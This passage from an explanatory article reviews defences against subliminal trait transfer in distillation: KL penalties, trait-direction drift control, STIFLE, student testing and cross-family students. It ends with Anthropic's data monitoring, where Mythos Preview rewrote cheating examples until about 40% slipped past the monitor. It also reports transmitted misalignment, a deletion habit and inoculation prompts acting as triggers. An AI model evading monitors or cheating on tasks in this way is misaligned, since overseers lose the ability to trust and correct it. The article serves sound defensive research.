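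SALVE only reads the data, so it doesn't interfere with the learning developers want, but it doesn't remove the trait either. Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets built to have a hidden effect. A single prompt may describe only the strongest influence in a dataset, which in ordinary data could be the subject matter.

### Penalising drift from the original model

A developer may suspect a dataset and still want the skill it teaches. Yanagisawa and colleagues handle this case by adding a second penalty during training, a method known as KL regularisation. At each token, the total is

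(usual penalty on the teacher's text) + λ × KL(base model's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

where λ sets the strength of the second part. Suppose that at some position the base model gives "7" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.50. With λ = 1, these are the average penalties for three possible students:

| Student's probability of "7" | Penalty on the teacher's text | Penalty for drift | Total |
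|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, like the base model | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.50, like the teacher | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.06 |

If the teacher's probability is q and the base model's is p₀, the total is lowest when the student's probability is (q + λp₀)/(1 + λ), which is halfway between the two models when λ = 1. This formula treats tokens that belong to a skill the same as tokens that belong to a trait, so we would expect the penalty to hold both back equally.

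Whether the penalty works seems to depend on its timing. In what Yanagisawa and colleagues call liminal training, λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. They also smooth the probabilities before comparing them, a step the example leaves out. They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Teacher models that favoured a particular animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and any mention of the animal.

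With ordinary training, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points, averaged over the run and over all five models. With liminal training, it rose by 0.9 points. The students' mathematics scores improved almost as much on average with liminal training (22.2 points) as with ordinary training (23.0). However, the Llama student gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. On number lists, liminal training reduced the rise in the animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2.

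A separate experiment compared schedules. GPT-4.1 nano solved maths problems in French, and a small Qwen student learned from its solutions. The researchers wanted the student to learn the mathematics without also learning to answer in French, so they tested it on English questions.

| Training | Answers in French, averaged over the run | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No drift penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
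| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The 5.5% measured before training is partly due to language detector error. Averaging over the whole run puts the late penalty at a disadvantage, since the student had no penalty during the first two passes. But the late penalty also did badly in mathematics, so an early one looks better on both measures. The simplest schedule, which drops the penalty after the first pass, kept 90% of the mathematics gain.

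Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why an early penalty has a lasting effect. Once λ reaches zero, nothing in the formula above keeps the student away from the teacher's probabilities. Keeping a student close to its base model doesn't always help, either. Feng and colleagues tried penalising large weight changes, which made the trait stronger.

The method also requires running the base model on every training example, which makes training slower. The researchers couldn't get misalignment to pass reliably to their student models, so they have no evidence on whether liminal training would stop it.

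### Holding back one known trait

The KL penalty resists every change, wanted or not. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tests a narrower one for a trait that the developer can already name. Before training, the researchers measure how a system prompt that produces the trait changes the base model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers. From this they calculate a list of weights, w, that combines the log-probabilities into a single score for the trait. During training, the software tracks

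drift = w · (student's log-probabilities − base model's log-probabilities)

The penalty is zero while the drift stays within a narrow band around zero. Outside the band, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. If the band ends at 0.1 and the drift reaches 0.5, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 times a constant that the developer chooses. The student can change freely in other respects.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from teachers with various system prompts. After ordinary training on a malicious teacher's lists, 29.5% of a student's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.4% when the researchers controlled the drift. Controlling the drift also reduced a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and a preference for dogs from 28.9% to 13.6%, not far above the untrained model's 10.3%.

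The narrower penalty reduced misalignment as much as a KL penalty with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, whereas the KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. With Llama students in the animal tests, the narrower penalty did lower accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points. But the main task was predicting number lists, which has no commercial use, so the comparison is little guide to how much accuracy either penalty would sacrifice in mathematics or programming.

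This method can't stop a trait nobody has thought of. The researchers also warn that a longer training run might bring the trait back while the score on a fixed measurement stays in the band.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, remove the need to know which trait is being passed on. Their method, STIFLE, relies on the idea that if one teacher writes data for many tasks, its trait should change every student's weights in about the same way, while the changes from learning skills should vary from task to task.

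Suppose a developer fine-tunes four copies of a base model, each on a different dataset from the same teacher, and measures how far the weights move along two directions:

| Dataset | Trait direction | Skill direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 9 |
| Second | 0.9 | 9 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 16 |
| Mean ÷ variance | 100 | 0.31 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing by the variance reverses this, because the datasets agree closely about the trait and hardly at all about the skill. In practice nobody knows the two directions beforehand, so STIFLE calculates

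u = S⁻¹m

where m is the average change in the weights and S is a table of how the changes vary and vary together across datasets. After scaling u to length 1, the developer can subtract the part of a student's weight change that lies along it:

new change = old change − α(old change · u)u

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely.

Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks, including number lists, code, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each test, they calculated u from nine tasks and applied it to the student trained on the tenth. In every task where they measured performance, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference without harming the student's performance. For the lists, they measured only whether the student kept to the format, but the tests also covered mathematics, common-sense questions and summaries.

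To find out what the direction represents, the developer sets α much higher. At values between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the teacher's animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. The model was also useless for its task at these values, but a developer would use this version only for diagnosis.

STIFLE always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find. A habit that all the tasks require, such as giving short answers, might look the same as a trait. Egan and colleagues used a single model with rank-8 LoRA, tested only animal preferences, and kept the same system prompt for every task. A hidden trigger would be harder to find, because the teacher's behaviour might not affect every dataset in the same way. The method also requires one fine-tuning run for each dataset.

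### Testing the student

The most informative test lets the student model choose how to complete a task. In the deletion study, students nearly always obeyed an instruction not to destroy anything, but their habit of deleting showed when they could complete a task by either deleting or archiving something. A benchmark that only tested whether students followed clear rules would have missed this habit.

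Developers should compare the student with a control student trained on a neutral teacher's answers to the same requests. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that training on neutral data also changed the probabilities of different animals, sometimes up and sometimes down. The changes were largest for animals that the model already favoured, with correlations of 0.83 for mathematics solutions and 0.87 for number lists. A developer who compares a student only with its earlier version could easily mistake these changes for inheritance. One student of each kind isn't enough, because the students in the deletion study varied widely.

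The wording of the test can also affect the result. Egan and colleagues trained students on worked reasoning, and these students showed little of the teacher's preference when asked the standard questions about animals. They showed more of it when the questions ended with an instruction to reason, as the training prompts had. A thorough test would therefore repeat the questions in the formats of the training data and under several system prompts. If the data came from several teachers, the test would also cover each teacher's subject, because Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a trait may appear only on the subject of the teacher it came from.

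### Does a different base model help?

A developer might avoid much of this work by choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this advice under fairly demanding conditions. Each student model was given 40,000 of a teacher's number lists and trained on the 10,000 it rated most typical of the trait. The table shows how often students exhibited the trait after training.

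| Trait and teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Qwen teacher | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Owls, Llama teacher | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Owls, Gemma teacher | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |
| Malice, Qwen teacher | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Malice, Llama teacher | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Malice, Gemma teacher | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Llama students hardly became malicious even with a Llama teacher, so their results for that trait are weak evidence of protection. The protection was otherwise strong, and students still learned the visible task. In the owl tests, students with an unfamiliar teacher predicted the tokens in their lists with at least 96% accuracy.

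But the advice protects only against signals that depend on one model's quirks. Traits that a reader could notice in the data still pass to a different model. A Qwen model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's solutions, for example, picked up its French. Fainter tendencies can also be passed on if the data are ordinary prose, as when correct science answers transmitted a willingness to accept harm.

A student that starts from random weights should be at least as well protected against one model's quirks, but the closest evidence comes from the small digit-recognition network.

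Changing the base model also has drawbacks that these studies didn't measure. The best available teacher may be a larger model from the same family, and developers often distil their own models. Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, which makes it hard to train one on the other's probabilities. Using another company's model may also breach that company's terms. For a developer who already has a good teacher from another family, switching is an easy precaution against the faintest signals, but filtering and testing are still needed.

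### What Anthropic says about its own practice

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but doesn't name those models there. It mentions deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning the data.

Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors its reinforcement learning for misconduct and uses the same tools to filter fine-tuning data. Some of that data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters could read those models' reasoning as well as their answers. Anthropic tested the monitoring on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and on examples of models cheating at their tasks. It reliably caught all of the datasets and about 90% of the kinds of cheating. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the cheating examples up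 to 50 times while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe problem.

As a further safeguard, Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't do it unasked. Clarke and colleagues found that such a prompt can become a trigger for the behaviour. In their experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed about the same as in the untrained model.

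Anthropic tested its monitoring with misconduct that a reader could see in a transcript. In its risk report, Anthropic does recognise that individually harmless examples can together mislead a model, and says this is harder to detect. It expects such faults to be inconsistent and less severe, at least in current models. The report's sections on the sources of misalignment and on training data don't mention subliminal learning.
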